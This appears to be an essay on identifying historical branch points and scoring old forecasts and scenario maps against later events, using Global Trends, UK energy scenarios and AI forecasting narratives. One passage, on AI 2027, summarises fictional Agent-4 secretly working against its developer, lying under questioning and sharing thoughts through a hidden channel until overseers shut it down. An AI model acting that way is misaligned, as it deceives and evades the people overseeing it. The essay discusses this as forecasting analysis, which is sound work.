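An event is *contingent* if it was not expected, given some stated theory or body of knowledge. Its contingency is the share of possible worlds, meaning all the ways the situation could have developed, in which it does not happen. An event that happens in 80% of possible worlds has a contingency of 20%.

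*Causal importance* has two parts. An event is *sufficient* to the extent that the outcome follows from it, and *necessary* to the extent that the outcome would not have happened without it. To be critical, an event must score well above 50% on at least one of these and well above zero on both. The second condition excludes trivial causes such as oxygen, which was necessary for the Great Fire of London but did almost nothing to bring it about.

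Suppose the dam ministry decides not to repair the dam, and the dam fails. The decision was 35% sufficient, since unrepaired dams of this kind fail 35% of the time. It was 95% necessary, since a repaired dam would have held 95% of the time. Both figures easily pass their thresholds. If the ministry was equally likely to choose either option, the decision was also contingent and therefore a critical event.

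To check such figures, García-Montoya and Mahoney look for the *closest possible inconsistent case*. For necessity, this is the smallest change to history that removes the event and still produces the outcome. The decision was not very necessary if, without it, the dam would still have failed in a slightly heavier storm, but it was close to essential if only an earthquake would have caused the failure.

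The definition has an awkward result when the ministry's choice was predictable. If the ministry was 90% likely to put off the repair, its decision is causally important but not contingent, so it does not count as critical. García-Montoya and Mahoney write that an individually important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. This is right for causes that are nearly sufficient, because an expected event that almost guarantees an outcome makes the outcome expected too. It doesn't seem to hold for causes that are mainly necessary. This dam's failure was unexpected, with only a 32% chance, even though the main decision behind it was expected.

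They think many puzzling outcomes arise gradually, from a lot of small, unremarkable causes that push the same way. Anyone who claims that one critical event explains an outcome should test the gradual explanation too.

### Does a juncture have to be a surprise?

Many scholars think contingency is the wrong test. Collier and Munck (2022) argue that the amount of contingency varies between critical junctures, and that researchers should assess it in each case instead of making it part of the definition. In the tradition they defend, a critical juncture is a large, rapid and discontinuous change that leaves a lasting legacy.

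Several writers go further and argue that what came before matters most. For Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a shock such as the colonisation of the Americas magnifies small existing differences between countries, which then drift apart. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons use the term "critical antecedents" for earlier differences that combine with people's choices during the juncture to produce the result. If they are right, a judge who lists only the dramatic weeks will miss the conditions that shaped the outcome.

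Capoccia replies that conditions often don't fully determine the result, and cites as an example Thomas Ertman's account of Britain's 1832 Reform Act, which widened the vote. People had been demanding parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century. The demand rose in hard times and fell in prosperity or national emergency, but for decades it produced no reform. Ertman attributes the change to a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, above all by the politicians Peel and Wellington. Other historians attribute it to a long build-up of pressure. Capoccia also points out that change can fail narrowly even when conditions favour it, and that bargaining can produce an arrangement that none of the parties wanted.

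Capoccia uses "contingency" to mean that people have real choices within limits set by earlier conditions. Collier and Munck criticise a stronger claim, that choices have effects but no causes of their own, and much of the disagreement is about that claim.

The traditional definition also excludes near misses, because it requires a critical juncture to be a large change. The judge is then back to selecting on the outcome. For a reference list, it seems better to include near misses and drop the requirement of surprise. A branch point's importance depends on whether an identifiable actor could have chosen otherwise and how much would have been different as a result. A predictable decision can meet both conditions, as the dam example shows.

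Two warnings in the same volume apply whichever side is right. David Waldner describes *backdoor paths*, in which one background condition causes both the supposed juncture and its supposed legacy, as good relations produced both the treaty and the low risk of catastrophe in the earlier example. In Sidney Tarrow's comparison of the 1968 protests in France, Italy and the United States, the intensity of the protests was a poor guide to their lasting effects. They were most explosive in France, but a conservative reaction there undid most of the changes and left few legacies. The effects lasted longer in Italy and the United States.

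### Reading uncertainty in *The Times*

All these methods look backwards, and a historian who knows the outcome may find it hard to set that knowledge aside. *Experiments About Institutions*, an earlier paper by Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, proposes that researchers can recognise critical junctures while they are happening, as moments of great uncertainty about future institutions. It argues that waiting until afterwards leads researchers to choose cases by their outcome and makes it impossible to study what people believed at the time. Those beliefs have their own effects. For example, the paper links people's confidence that a state will defeat its opponents to their willingness to take disputes to its courts.

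They and two co-authors tried this on a large scale in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold* (Callen, Levy and colleagues, 2026). They trained a classifier based on a large language model to recognise uncertainty about institutions in newspaper text. They ran it on 11.95 million articles that *The Times* of London printed between 1800 and 2019, and concentrated on the last 120 years. The resulting index measures how unsettled institutions looked to people who did not yet know what would happen.

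The index signaled the First World War earlier than established measures of geopolitical and economic risk did. It also rises in periods when no formal change followed, so it can pick up near misses that a list of reforms and revolutions would leave out. Because it measures every period the same way, a judge can use it to compare two candidate junctures without relying on how famous they later became.

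Callen and colleagues support the index by comparing it with established measures and known upheavals. The comparison shows that the index contains something the other indices lack, but it is weaker evidence that the extra signal is correct. A rise in the index looks right if institutions then change, and if they don't, Callen and colleagues can call the period a near miss, even though a false alarm would look the same. Better evidence would be a list of near misses that historians had drawn up from government archives without seeing the index. Another test would be whether institutions changed more often after high readings than after low ones, over many countries and decades.

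The early signal of the war may also partly reflect hindsight. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about 1914, so a classifier built on one could treat an article about the Balkans as a sign of trouble partly because the training text describes what came next. Researchers who test AI forecasters on old questions have the same problem. A model trained only on text from before the war would show whether the signal depends on hindsight, if researchers could find enough text to train it.

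Newspapers are also an imperfect record of what people believed. The Keynes Fund, which supports economic research at Cambridge, describes another text-based index of uncertainty that rose before the First World War and then fell steadily towards the war's end, partly because of censorship. A newspaper index may be least reliable in a war, when much is undecided and the government controls what papers print. *The Times* is also a single British paper, so it is probably a better guide to what worried people in London than in Delhi.

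Even a perfect record of beliefs would miss some junctures, because people can be wrong about how open their future is. The governments that signed the Treaty of Rome did not foresee what Article 177 would do, so newspapers had no reason to print anxious articles about it. People can also be uncertain about something already settled, as when villagers don't know whether their river will flood, although the rain that will flood it has already fallen in the mountains.

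Tarrow (2017), in *The World Changed Today!*, doubts for a related reason that anyone can recognise a critical juncture as it happens. On the morning of 11 September 2001, Tarrow told David Collier on the phone that the world had changed, but now sees this as a reaction to the horror of the attacks, not an analysis. Much of the lasting effect came through small legal steps that nobody could have predicted that day. For example, the American government can keep evidence out of court to protect state secrets, and the legal scholar Laura Donohue found that private contractors had come to benefit from this rule in disputes over patents, employment and the environment. An index of uncertainty would probably have jumped in September 2001, but it would have reflected only the loosening of constraints. The legacy, which the definition also requires, took years to appear.

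Other researchers use news text to predict disruptive events rather than to measure uncertainty. BSE Focus' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a model that separates higher-risk from lower-risk periods relatively well, although events such as coups are rare. Coups lower income per person by around 10 to 14% within a decade. Predictions of disruptive events are easier to check than an index of uncertainty because a coup, for example, either happens or doesn't. But a model trained only on events that happened can't learn what a near miss looks like.

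A judge can use Callen and colleagues' index to choose which years to examine, but still needs the documents to identify who could have settled a question, what the options were and how long they stayed open. Their most striking result is that uncertainty about institutions in the United States and Britain is now as high as in the early 1940s, although the archive they describe ends in 2019. Other leading measures of risk do not capture this signal. If the institutions of both countries look much the same in twenty years, historians will have to decide whether the index detected a near miss or gave a false alarm.

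## How can an old map of branch points be scored?

American intelligence agencies have tried to grade their own estimates since the early Cold War. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, quotes the view that no question to an estimator is more legitimate than the one in the title, or harder to answer. One early practice, the "post-mortem", was a review of important estimates to find the biggest gaps in what analysts knew.

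A map of branch points is harder to score because someone first has to make a reference list of the choices that mattered or nearly did.

Nobody seems to have published a complete method for scoring a map against such a list, so the procedure below combines existing ideas with new ones. Two of its five measures, and the idea of separate teams working from the same written rules, come from *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), which studied whether people can tell at the time which events historians will later consider important. The rival list made from headlines, the check for vague entries, and the measures for actors, timing and signposts are additions that nobody has properly tested.

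### The procedure

1. Freeze the map. Save the version its makers published, with the date, and copy every fork into a plain list that gives the actor, the options, the deadline and the signposts. Leave a blank wherever the map has none.
2. Ask people who have not seen the map to draw up the reference list, near misses included. For each fork, they record who could settle it, what the options were, and the last date on which a choice was still useful.
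3. Make a rival list. Take the newspapers from the month the map came out, count which open questions they covered most, and write these up as forks until there are as many as on the map.
4. Mix the map's forks with the rival list's, remove anything that shows where each came from, and have two judges match them to the reference list by written rules.
5. Calculate the measures for both lists, and publish the judges' disagreements with the scores.

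Freezing matters because forecasters revise their maps. In 1997 the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for US intelligence agencies, expected North Korea to become a normal state by 2010, according to the Atlantic Council. In 2004 the National Intelligence Council expected a crisis over North Korea to come to a head within fifteen years. Both forecasts appeared in its *Global Trends* series, so a reviewer who graded the series as a whole could credit it with whichever turned out right.

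The reference list should come from people with no stake in the result. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same rule makes sense for judges. In the ideal version described by Risi and colleagues, a team of experts would write a codebook for rating events, practise until its members agreed, and then rate events as they happened. Decades later, a new team would rate the same events with the same codebook.

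Comparing the map with the rival list tests whether the map told people anything that a newspaper reader did not already know. The comparison is fair even for an intelligence agency's map. Treverton (2021), who chaired the National Intelligence Council, writes in *Global Trends* that hardly any secret information helps when looking more than a year or so ahead.

### How much the matching rules matter

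Risi and colleagues studied almost two million cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. State Department historians later chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers tried to predict the historians' choices in two ways.

One prediction used only the labels that diplomats had put on each cable, such as how secret or urgent it was. The other came from a machine-learning model that also analysed the text and was trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. The table shows how both did on the 1979 cables, of which the historians had chosen 168.

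| Method | Cables flagged | Flagged cables that historians chose | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 16.1% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose, and *recall* is the share of the historians' choices that the method flagged. The diplomats had some sense of what was important, since eight of the ten cables that their labels ranked highest across the whole period concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But they marked far too much as important, and newspapers probably do too.

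The researchers also read the 173 cables that the model had flagged and the historians had not chosen. Of these, 83 were about the same subjects as the 27 correct ones. A judge who accepted those 83 as correct would raise the model's precision from 13.5% to 55% without changing the model.

For maps, the judges need to agree on what counts as a match before they see the entries. A strict rule could require the same choice by the same actor within the period the map covers, while a loose rule could accept the same topic. The judges should report both scores, because a map that does well only under the loose rule has probably listed the topics people would argue about but missed the decisions.

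### Five measures

**Precision** is the share of a map's forks that appear on the reference list. Unlike recall, it penalizes a map for listing extra forks. A map with 200 forks that includes seven of the eight on the reference list has a recall of 88% and a precision of 3.5%.

Some forks arise only if something else happens first. If a map has a fork about how to enforce a treaty and nobody signs the treaty, the judges should leave that fork out of the score.

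**Recall** is the share of the reference list that the map included. It matters more than precision to a government worried about surprises, but less to a busy minister.

**Actor and options.** For each match, the judges check whether the map named the actor with the power to settle the question, and whether it included both the option that actor chose and the main alternative. A map names the wrong actor if it lists parliament for a decision that a regulator makes alone.

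**Timing.** A warning is in time if it came early enough to act on. A map published in March 2025 was too late for a law that had to be in force by January 2026 and took eighteen months to pass and apply.

The judges list the signposts that appeared before each fork was settled. They exclude any that would have appeared whatever the outcome, then count how many of the rest pointed to the branch that followed.

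### A worked case

A map has ten forks, and the reference list for the same period has eight. Four of the map's forks match forks on the reference list, three of them in time. A rival list of ten forks matches three.

| Measure | Map | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Recall | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Important forks named in time | 3 of 8 | at most 3 of 8 |

The map left out half of the forks that mattered, and six of its ten forks either never came up or never became important. It included one more important fork than the newspaper headlines did. If all three of the headline matches were also in time, the two lists tie on the number of important forks identified in time, which is the measure a minister would care about most.

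A lead of one fork doesn't show that the map was better than the headlines. For example, both lists might include the same two forks, with two more only on the map's list and one more only on the headlines' list. If the lists were equally good, each fork that appears on only one list would be equally likely to come from either, so a two-to-one split would be no more remarkable than two heads in three coin tosses.

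Even a perfect map could not have shown a statistically significant advantage over the headlines here. It would have found the headlines' three forks and five others. If each of those five forks were equally likely to favor either method, all five would favor the same one by chance one time in sixteen, and researchers usually want odds below one in twenty. If the result in the example were typical, it would take about fourteen such maps, on separate subjects or periods, to show that maps beat headlines.

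The score also weights all eight forks equally. One of the four the map missed could have mattered more than the other seven combined, so whoever draws up the reference list should mark the most important forks before anyone does the matching. The score doesn't measure whether anyone used the map, either.

A single scored map is still useful as a post-mortem. Its makers can check what the four forks they missed have in common. If three were court decisions and nobody who worked on the map knew any law, they can invite a lawyer next time.

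### Hindsight

Judges who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was inevitable. Their list of branch points will leave out near misses and include whatever led up to the result. Hiding the map from them doesn't solve this, because they still know what happened.

It helps to build the reference list in two stages. The judges first go through documents from each year and list the choices people at the time considered open, and only afterward decide which of these turned out to matter. They should also write a sentence or two on how each choice could have gone the other way, and drop any choice for which they can't.

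A judge should also consider separately whether an entry was wrong and whether it was unreasonable when it was made. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which ten experts looked back at British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009. Many of those scenarios included coal power stations capturing and burying their carbon on a large scale by 2022, but Britain had none. One participant thought the expectation had been perfectly reasonable, since oil companies had used the technology for years. Another thought it had mainly served to delay regulation. A score based on the outcome cannot settle this disagreement.

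Later events can also change what matters. Risi and colleagues test the philosopher Arthur Danto's claim that even an observer who knew everything about the present could not tell which events would be historic, because that depends on what happens afterwards. One of the cables that the model ranked lowest was part of a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. It looked like routine paperwork in the 1970s, but historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights. A reference list for a map published five years ago is therefore provisional, and somebody should redo it when the map is ten years old and again when it is twenty.

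### Vague forks

Every January the consultancy Eurasia Group publishes ten political risks for the coming year, and its subsidiary GZERO reviews them when the year ends. The first item in GZERO's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* is a worsening lack of international leadership, with new power vacuums and bolder rogue actors. That description would fit almost any recent year.

Judges can check the map by matching it against the wrong period or the wrong country. If an entry written in 2025 fits the events of 2005 and 2015 about as well as those of 2025, it should not count as a match for 2025. This check takes little effort and catches entries that seem impressive only because the reader supplies the details.

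Some vagueness is harder to notice. A specialist at the British workshop pointed out that carbon capture is "a bunch of very, very different things all under one umbrella". Some parts of it are decades old, and others barely exist. Two judges scoring the entry "whether carbon capture succeeds" could therefore disagree about whether it had.

The better remedy is to write the map precisely from the start. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this for three scenarios about technology and US-China relations. It broke each one into measurable near-term predictors, much like a question cluster, and asked a crowd to forecast them. It then compared the forecasts with projections from past data to see where the crowd expected a break with the trend.

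### The alternative that nobody saw

Because only one branch happens, the judges can match a fork and still be wrong about how much it mattered.

Like historians, the judges can look for a similar place that chose differently. Conditional forecasts made before the choice also help, because they show what well-informed people expected from each option. If neither exists, the judges should give a range. If a fork is important on one reasonable account of the alternative and trivial on another, they should list it with a question mark and calculate the score both with and without it.

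Having few cases makes all of this worse, and pooling maps is hard because they can overlap. The editions of *Global Trends* that looked ahead to 2015, 2020 and 2025 all cover the financial crisis of 2008 or its aftermath, so they can be right or wrong about the same events and provide less evidence than three maps that don't overlap.

### Warnings that people heed

A forecast can change what it describes, which Sarma and colleagues list as one obstacle to validating AGI forecasts. If engineers warn that a dam will fail and the government repairs it, the dam holds and the warning looks like a false alarm.

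Scoring forks instead of outcomes removes part of the problem. The engineers' map had a fork at which the ministry could repair the dam or leave it. The ministry did face that choice, and its decision had lasting effects, so the fork belongs on the reference list and counts as a match for the map. A flat prediction that the dam would fail, by contrast, would be wrong.

The hard part is then compiling the reference list, because the people who do it have to search budgets, inspection reports and minutes for preventions that drew little attention.

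Scorers also need a strict rule for failed warnings, since the makers of any such warning can say that people listened and prevented the danger. A reasonable rule is to accept this excuse only if somebody with the power to act did so after the warning and gave the same danger as the reason. Scorers can also check places that did little or nothing. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Italy spent much less and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But Italian firms also used software that suppliers elsewhere had repaired, so Italy may have benefited from other countries' spending.

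If two of the six unmatched forks in the worked case were warnings that people heeded, adding them to the reference list would lengthen it from eight forks to ten. The map's precision would rise from 40% to 60%, and its recall from 50% to 60%. Scorers should publish the figures for both lists.

Warnings can also cause the events they describe. If a map shows an arms race as the likely path, two governments may start one because of it, and the map's makers would then get credit for foreseeing it.

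### The record of *Global Trends*

The National Intelligence Council has published a *Global Trends* report about every four years since 1997, each looking roughly fifteen to twenty years ahead. In the edition about 2040, the council writes that the aim is to help people prepare for an array of possible futures. It does not offer the reports as predictions.

Reviewers have mostly graded old maps of branch points as if they were predictions. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) judged six of the 2004 edition's main points right, three partly right and four wrong. The 2004 edition foresaw strained American alliances, growing rivalry with China, and North Korean missiles that could reach the United States. It expected populist leaders in Latin America and Asia, but not in the United States or Britain. It underestimated Russia and treated globalisation as close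 to irreversible.

Thirteen points are a small sample of a 119-page report, and the reviewer picked them knowing how 2020 had turned out. A different thirteen could have given a much better or much worse result. The reviewer also graded some points without considering what kind of statement the report was making. One of the four "wrong" points is a war over Taiwan, which the report said might follow if Taiwan declared independence. Taiwan did not, so a judge applying the rule for conditional forks would set this point aside.

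The Washington Times (2012) criticised the December 2000 edition, published nine months before September 11, for mentioning neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. Michael Horowitz, a critic of the series, told the paper that people inside and outside the agencies knew the threat from such groups was growing but lacked the imagination to see what could happen. The omission is a serious miss for a prediction. A map would have required more than an entry saying that a large attack at home was possible, because officials also needed to know what they could still change, such as the locks on cockpit doors.

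The National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarises the most thorough review, an academic study of the first four editions that the council itself commissioned. The reviewers found that the reports correctly predicted the direction of trends such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but tended to underestimate how fast things would change. They thought the reports assumed too readily that the United States would stay at the centre, and paid too little attention to crises and ideology. They also recommended more war games to explore how countries might behave at tipping points.

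That recommendation is the closest to a question about branch points. Wirtz and George (2022), who assessed the forecasts in the 2008 edition, note in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* that people in their field have spent little time working out why such reports succeed, fail or miss important developments.

### Scoring the 2008 edition

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) is a good candidate for a trial, because it was meant to help readers recognise signposts and find opportunities to intervene. It also lists eight "key uncertainties", which can serve as its branch points.

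The next table pairs each of the eight uncertainties with a well-known later decision on the same topic. Choosing those decisions with the uncertainties in view violates the second step of the procedure, so the table illustrates the method but is not a fair score.

| Uncertainty in 2008 | A later decision on the topic | Does the entry give the choice and the actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the move away from oil and gas be complete by 2025? | Subsidies for solar and wind power in many countries | No |
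| How fast will the climate change, and where? | None, since nobody decides this directly | No |
| Will mercantilism return and global markets shrink? | American tariffs on Chinese goods, 2018 | No |
| Will China and Russia move towards democracy? | China abolishes presidential term limits, 2018 | Roughly, for China |
| Will fear of a nuclear Iran start a regional arms race? | The 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018 | No |
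| Will the Middle East, and above all Iraq, become more stable? | American troops leave Iraq, 2011 | No |
| Will Europe and Japan cope with ageing populations? | Germany admits hundreds of thousands of refugees, 2015 | No |
| Will the major powers adapt international institutions? | The United States blocks new appeal judges at the World Trade Organization until the court stops working in 2019 | No |

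Seven of the eight entries match under the loose rule, but only one matches under the strict rule. Most would also fail the check against the wrong period, since people could have asked in 1990, for example, whether the Middle East would become more stable.

An independent reference list would probably include Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016, and governments' first responses to Covid-19. None of these is among the eight. The 2008 edition does discuss a pandemic elsewhere as a possible shock, but a judge who counted it would also have to count every other shock in the text, which would lower precision.

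None of the eight has a latest date for a choice, so the edition mostly can't be scored on timing. It does include one useful lead time, from a study which found that a new way of producing energy takes an average of 25 years to spread widely. By that figure, anything that would replace oil and gas by 2025 had to be on the market around 2000, eight years before the report came out. The council recognised that small-scale technologies could spread faster, and correctly picked out solar power, wind and batteries.

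Its signposts can be tested too. The council expected a sustained fall in oil and gas prices to make political and economic liberalisation in Russia more likely. Oil fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, and Russia did not liberalise. This counts against the signpost, though a single case can't refute a claim about likelihood. The council also thought that a growing middle class in China would raise the chances of liberalisation and perhaps of nationalism, so this signpost pointed to two different outcomes.

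The 2008 edition did improve on the 2004 one. The council had described globalisation as nearly irreversible in 2004, but in 2008 it listed the retreat of global markets as an open question.

### Tests of ranges

Energy and climate scenarios contain numbers, so reviewers can check whether the real figure fell between the highest and lowest scenario. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has plotted four generations of its emissions scenarios against actual world emissions. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* makes the same kind of comparison for 1990 to 2017 or 2018, and finds that emissions followed the medium scenarios fairly closely.

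The British energy scenarios did worse. Gharde and colleagues' project reviewed more than 80 of them. Britain's energy demand fell by about a fifth, from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one scenario explored demand close to the 2022 level, and some had it rising above the 2002 level. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, which was more than in most of the scenarios. The scenario that came close on demand was from the Tyndall Centre, which also ran the review, but others can easily check the figures.

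A range test is easier to pass when the range is wide, and passing it does not show what choices people made. Emissions could stay in the middle of the range because governments made a difficult decision that held them there, or because nobody decided anything.

Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues came closer to scoring branch points in *Energy scenario choices*. They reviewed twelve British energy scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 and asked whether the exercises were built around the same factors that someone would now use to write alternative histories of British energy. They called the factors in those histories "historical branching points".

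The factors mostly reflected the debates of the day. The government's 1978 forecast followed the first oil crisis. A 1982 model had versions with and without nuclear power, possibly because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A 1994 exercise combined three interest rates with six sets of conditions, such as high oil prices or stronger environmental concern, to make 18 scenarios. Trutnevyte and colleagues conclude that planners should think harder about structural changes, such as shifts in who governs the energy system.

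This finding is the best reason to include the headline list in any score. If planners tend to choose the uncertainties that everybody is already discussing, a map may add little to what the newspapers already report. Publication dates also matter. Few organisations published national energy scenarios between 1982 and 1994, when the government privatised the gas and electricity industries, so there are few maps from that period to score.

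Reviewers have reason to test outcomes because the statistics already exist, while a reference list takes months to compile and can be disputed. The usual standards for scenarios can also be applied before anyone knows what happened. *Polyscene* (2026) lists plausibility, internal consistency, relevance, challenge and how much the scenarios differ from one another. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had defined a scenario as a way to focus attention on causal processes and decision points, but a set can meet all five standards without including any choice that later mattered.

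Sometimes a map's sponsor excludes the most important fork before the map is made. When the IPCC commissioned new emissions scenarios in the 1990s, its terms of reference ruled out additional climate policies. This was sensible for a baseline, because governments wanted to see what would happen if they did nothing more. But it left out the decision that governments most needed to make, so the scenarios can't be scored on that decision, however well their emissions figures held up.

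## How well did AI scenarios find the decisions of 2025 and 2026?

Three well-known narratives about advanced AI are now old enough to compare, at least in part, with events. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Kokotajlo and four others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Reviewers of all three have mostly checked whether AI improved as fast as predicted. They have paid much less attention to whether the narratives included the choices that governments and companies went on to face.

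### What each narrative names

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay for a workshop on detailed stories about the future. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each later year through 2026 as if the previous ones had happened. The essay therefore follows a single path. In 2025 developers get better answers by letting models work for longer instead of making them bigger, and in 2026 AI assistants become useful for serious work. Government decisions appear as background. By 2024 the United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs, and by 2026 various countries have patchy, poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda. No government or company weighs one option against another, so the essay has no real decision points.

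*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page argument that AGI is likely by 2027, that companies will spend up to a trillion dollars on computing clusters, and that the United States and China will race. It contains two clear choices. One is whether American companies protect their algorithms and trained models from foreign spies. Aschenbrenner devoted about a third of his policy programme to this, because he thought the country with the most computing power could gain a lasting advantage from it only if others could not copy its methods. The other is whether the American government starts its own formal AGI project, which he expected in 2027 or 2028.

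The 2025 scenario has many more. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models run from Agent-1 to Agent-4, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The table lists the main choices for which the story gives an actor, at least two options and a date. The last three occur only in the ending where OpenBrain slows down.

| Date in the story | Who chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China's leader | Leave AI to separate companies, or pool their work in one national effort |
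| Mid-2026 | Chinese leaders | Steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk tighter security |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain | Release Agent-2, or keep it for the company's own research |
| February 2027 | The American President | Anything from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | The White House | Take up China's interest in an arms control treaty, or try to extend the American lead |
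| September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Stop using Agent-4, or go on while DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | A joint committee of company and government | Slow down, or go on |
| November 2027 | The President | Leave OpenBrain's American rivals alone, or hand it most of their computing power |
| December 2027 | The American and Chinese governments | Do nothing, go to war, pause, merge their research, or create an international regulator |
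| February 2028 | The President | Hold back, race to win, or make a deal |

The story splits at the October vote. Researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House then uses its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise, adding safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

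In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, questions the copies separately, and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models. In the other ending, the company keeps using Agent-4.

This is a proper decision point, with an identifiable actor and a short window. The story also shows people making choices too late. The President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract in February 2027, but Chinese spies steal Agent-2 shortly afterward. In July, rival American companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but the President already supports the company.

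Kokotajlo and his co-authors warned that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. In their story, AI takes most of 2027 to go from a capable research engineer to being better than all humans at everything, and they thought this could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Eight of the ten choices in the table come after 2026, in the period they trusted less.

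### Grades for the 2021 essay and *Situational Awareness*

*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the 2021 essay with Kokotajlo year by year. The essay correctly predicted training runs that cost more than $100 million, models that write notes to themselves as they work, and teams of AI agents that check one another. Kokotajlo thought he had been lucky to get the years right. He had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and he had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories.

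The largest error was about propaganda. In the essay, political groups use AI to shape opinion so effectively that the internet splits into separate territories, one for the Western left and another for the Western right. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but added that nobody outside the platforms can measure the effect well.

He attributes the error to people's choices. In 2021 large technology companies seemed to be moderating content in ways that favoured the left, and he assumed the trend would continue. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, that kind of moderation went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched sides and supported Donald Trump. A few owners and executives could have decided this either way, but the essay treated it as a trend.

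The essay also dated one important government decision too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the essay had predicted. A chip company that had planned around the essay would have expected the restrictions but not been ready when they came.

Graders of *Situational Awareness* have mostly worked from a list of its predictions. A scorecard for the essay's second anniversary covers eight. It rates three as on track (the abilities of AI models at office work, the growth of computing power and the scale of investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Its maker wrote down in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which other graders should copy. An earlier review, from March 2026, found that AI companies' revenue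 was at most about $60 billion a year, against the $100 billion Aschenbrenner had expected by mid-2026. Both reviewers relied heavily on the AI model Claude for their research, so they may share some errors.

Aschenbrenner's wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept the best methods to themselves. In mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were three to six months behind the leading models. His defenders can reply that the best models are still private, and one reader of the scorecard argued that the prediction was not clearly wrong.

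Of these grades, this one matters most to a decision point. The choice to protect secrets was important in the essay because protection was supposed to deny China the technology. If a similar model is free to download a few months later, protection mainly delays China by those months. That delay may still be very valuable in a close race, but it is a smaller benefit than Aschenbrenner described, and a government should take that into account when deciding how much to spend on security.

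The scorecard lists the government's AGI project as one of its two open predictions because the project hadn't happened and the deadline hadn't passed. The grade doesn't cover who would have to approve such a project or what else a government might do.

### Grades for *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own scenario. For each number in the scenario, it estimated how fast the real world had moved by comparison, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

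Overall, they estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the story's pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they thought AI abilities were a better guide to progress. AI systems' ability to do long software tasks grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the writers' published graph, but that graph contained an error. Measured against the writers' model, it grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

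The writers described their method as checking whether events are roughly on track, measuring the speed, and adjusting the forecast. This method tracks how quickly the world is following the scenario, but it has no step for checking whether events have branched onto a different path. The omission was partly unavoidable, because the parts of the scenario set in 2025 contain hardly any choices with a stated alternative.

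One of their findings affects a fork, though. In the story, other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but by early 2026 the lead among the top American companies was closer to zero to two months. A committee that controls a company with a nine-month lead can slow the whole frontier by slowing that company. If two rivals are a month behind, the committee's vote mostly decides which company comes first, and slowing the frontier takes several companies acting together or a government with power over all of them. In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain in November 2027, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

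AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month going into 2027. Changing the actors in response to a scenario's grade is more useful than changing a date.

An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions and gives each a status:

| Status | Predictions |
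|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of the story | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. The share is 87% (27 of 31) if we leave out the predictions that are emerging or not yet testable. The tracker's maker, who is independent of the project, noticed that most of the late predictions were about what AI can do, while several about security and government had come early.

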